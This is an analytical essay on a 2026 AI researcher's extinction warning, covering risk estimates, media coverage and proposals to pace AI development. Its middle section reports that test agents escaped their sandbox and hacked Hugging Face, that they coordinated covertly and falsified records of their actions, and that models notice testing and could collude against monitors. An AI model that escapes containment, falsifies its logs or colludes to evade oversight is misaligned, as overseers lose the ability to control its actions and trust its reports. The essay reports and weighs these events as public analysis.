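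Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

"Most people" means more than 4.1 billion deaths, but it could leave billions of survivors, and Christiano says only that this *could* happen. His 4% and 15% seem to be estimates of losing control, not of extinction. He calls them subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is. They imply that he expects the danger to grow. If humans keep control through the first year, the chance of losing it in the following two is about 11.5% (1 − 0.85/0.96), or nearly 6% a year.

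Christiano's statement may be the most informative of the replies because he seems to have changed his mind, whereas Hinton was repeating a view he had held for some time. Semafor describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. He had earlier put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. If he still held that estimate, a 15% chance within three years would leave only seven percentage points for all later years.

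Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios his 25% estimate in 2025, so he was not replying to Coxon. His phrase "really, really badly" is about as vague as Musk's "goes bad" and could cover a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. In January 2026, he warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

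Amodei gave a more specific warning in an essay published on September 12. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers), as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow if AI grew more powerful without guardrails. Damage on that scale would be hundreds of times California's threshold for a catastrophe. People would probably die as hospitals and power grids failed, but nearly everyone would survive.

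Semafor's headline grouped Christiano's statement with Hinton's as a "human extinction warning". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* said that influential figures had echoed Hubinger's position for years, and gave Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction and Amodei's 25% as examples. The article explained that "doom" is a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe, but only after presenting the two numbers together.

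Novara Media also confused the two researchers' time frames in its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, while Hubinger gave the ten-year period. If Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10%, spread evenly over ten years, a little over 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. He considers current models low risk, so he presumably puts the risk in those early years lower than that.

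Combining the warnings may have made them easier to dismiss. RAND's researchers thought that killing every person would be extraordinarily hard. That view is a reason to doubt Hubinger's warning but a poor reason to doubt Christiano's, because people could permanently lose control of AI even if billions survived.

### Why Coxon's posts spread

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), puts Coxon's first post at 169 million views by 13 September, which is about 28 times Leike's total. One person can account for several views.

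paddo's explanation is that Coxon's senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Earlier resignations had mostly met with silence from inside the companies. This time Hubinger endorsed the warning and attached a number to it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution".

Lichtenberg emphasizes the public mood. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices. People who were already angry with AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst about them. But people can oppose data centres over electricity bills without having any view on extinction.

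He also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so they repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. A cascade can start with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

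Coxon also had some help from the press. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, paddo notes, which suggests he had arranged the coverage in advance. People who resign in public often arrange coverage this way, and the coverage alone doesn't explain 169 million views.

The July break-in at Hugging Face probably contributed to Coxon's reach. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, says it gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. But the break-in cannot fully explain that reach, because more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about pacing AI development that same month, after news of the escape, and drew far less attention. The support from Hubinger and others is the clearest difference between Coxon's case and the earlier ones, but a single case is not enough to separate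 the effect of that support from luck.

### What the Hugging Face break-in shows

The break-in began as an OpenAI test of how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with their safeguards reduced to see the most they could do. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the system that was supposed to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's computers.

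METR's investigation, as Franzen summarizes it, found that the agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. Some risked their own scores to run experiments whose results might help the group. Agents also falsified some of the records of what they had done. Amodei called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective".

Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. They were supposed to have read-only internet access, but the old wiki accepted edits through the kind of request they could still make. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked into three organizations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC7.

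These incidents show that agents can cooperate on a large scale without being told to. The falsified records are perhaps the most worrying, since developers rely on records to find out what an agent has done. The cooperation also matters because some safety plans have one AI system watch another, and those plans fail if the two collude.

The evidence about extinction is much weaker. The agents lacked most of what RAND's researchers thought an AI would need in order to kill everyone. OpenAI had also asked the agents to hack and had weakened their safeguards, so their behavior is poor evidence of how agents act in ordinary use.

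How much the break-in should change someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on how much more likely such an event is if AI will cause human extinction than if it won't. Someone who put the risk at 5% and thought a break-in twice as likely in the first case should raise their estimate to about 9.5%. If they thought it only 1.2 times as likely, they should raise it to about 6%. The smaller change seems more reasonable, because even an optimist would expect early agents to misbehave in tests. But anyone who was reassured because they believed AI never does such things unprompted has lost that reason for confidence.

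The botnet Amodei describes would be more serious than OpenAI's agents in July because it would be persistent. People could switch off the computers those agents were running on, but they might be unable to clear a botnet from millions of machines around the world. An AI that survived on those machines would have escaped human control in a way the July agents did not. It would still need a way to kill people who had unplugged their computers.

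Amodei's prediction will be hard to check even by September 2027, because he said a swarm could be *capable* of this, and an AI might have the ability without ever using it.

### Too few details

Forlini mainly complains that Coxon was vague. He supplied no emails or examples of misconduct, named no project that regulators could stop, and proposed no legislation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, said that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing about the companies that wasn't public.

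Coxon's interview with Axios supports Krietzberg. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). His charge that neither company is "acting responsibly" therefore rests on the view that racing towards superintelligence is irresponsible in itself. That view is reasonable, but someone who has never worked at an AI company could also hold it.

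He told Axios that models know when they are being tested, and that this is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Other sources also provided some of the specifics Forlini wanted. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* mentions a safety commitment that Anthropic abandoned in February and a version of its Mythos model that escaped a controlled test environment in April.

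Coxon called for a coordinated slowdown and wrote that avoiding a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Forlini therefore overstates her case when she says that he doesn't suggest what to do, although he didn't say who would impose the ban, how long it would last or how anyone would enforce it.

The larger gap in his posts is the route to extinction. He wrote that superhuman systems will soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", but he did not explain why such a system would kill people, or how it would reach the remote communities that RAND's researchers expected to survive. Bensinger and colleagues have tried to answer the first question, and Christiano explained part of the route the day after Coxon's posts. Nobody could fit the whole argument into seven posts, but most people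 who saw them probably never read a longer version.

### Did the warning serve the industry?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He writes that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that journalists have few resources for questioning it. So when a junior researcher predicts the end of the world, journalists assume that the people who make the technology know best. Ball thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

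He is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on extinction. Several reports also overstated Coxon's authority. ABC7, for example, called him a safety researcher, although his job was to help make models more capable.

The claim that the story came from the AI industry is weaker. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI. ABC7 notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. The industry has amplified the idea and profited from the attention, but didn't invent it. Ignoring the probabilities would also be a mistake, because bad framing doesn't reduce a danger.

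Other critics suspected marketing, as they had with the 2023 statement. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or deliberate "fear marketing".

Coxon denied this in the posts, writing that "this is not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation because he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Employees have to stay for six months, and he had been there for four. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if fear made AI companies in general look more valuable. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too, so he seems unlikely to have been trying to promote it.

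His denial covers only himself. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. But Hubinger had said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for aligning the technology it was racing to build, and a company would be unlikely to choose to tell investors that before a share offering. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until the next year while it focused on safety (Choe, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*). If fear reliably raised share prices, that would have been a good time for OpenAI to sell. The timing is suspicious enough to justify the question, but nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic planned the posts.

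### Slowing down

Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before, he had called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He believed that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three parts. Anthropic committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to the company's systems and lets them report incidents independently. The other two depend on agreement among companies and governments, including authoritarian ones. Altman backed the call for pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too.

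paddo objects that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite treatment. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon thought a private company should not launch the last stage of the race by itself, and Amodei's plan let Anthropic go on setting its own pace. This is mostly fair, though "the opposite" is too strong. Outside evaluators can tell the public what a company is doing, which is more than Coxon's former employers had allowed before, but they can't order it to stop.

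Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would therefore benefit Anthropic, which is a reason to let governments set the terms but not to reject a slowdown.

Politicians reacted quickly. Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing it, though he had been working on legislation before Coxon resigned.

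Polls from around this time mostly measured attitudes to data centres. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said it is not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate". Lichtenberg reports that Gallup and The Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, more than opposed nuclear plants.

These results don't show that Coxon or Hubinger changed anyone's mind about extinction. Showing that would require polls that asked similar people about extinction before and after 8 September. Axios points out that Americans were growing more negative about AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before the warnings reached them.
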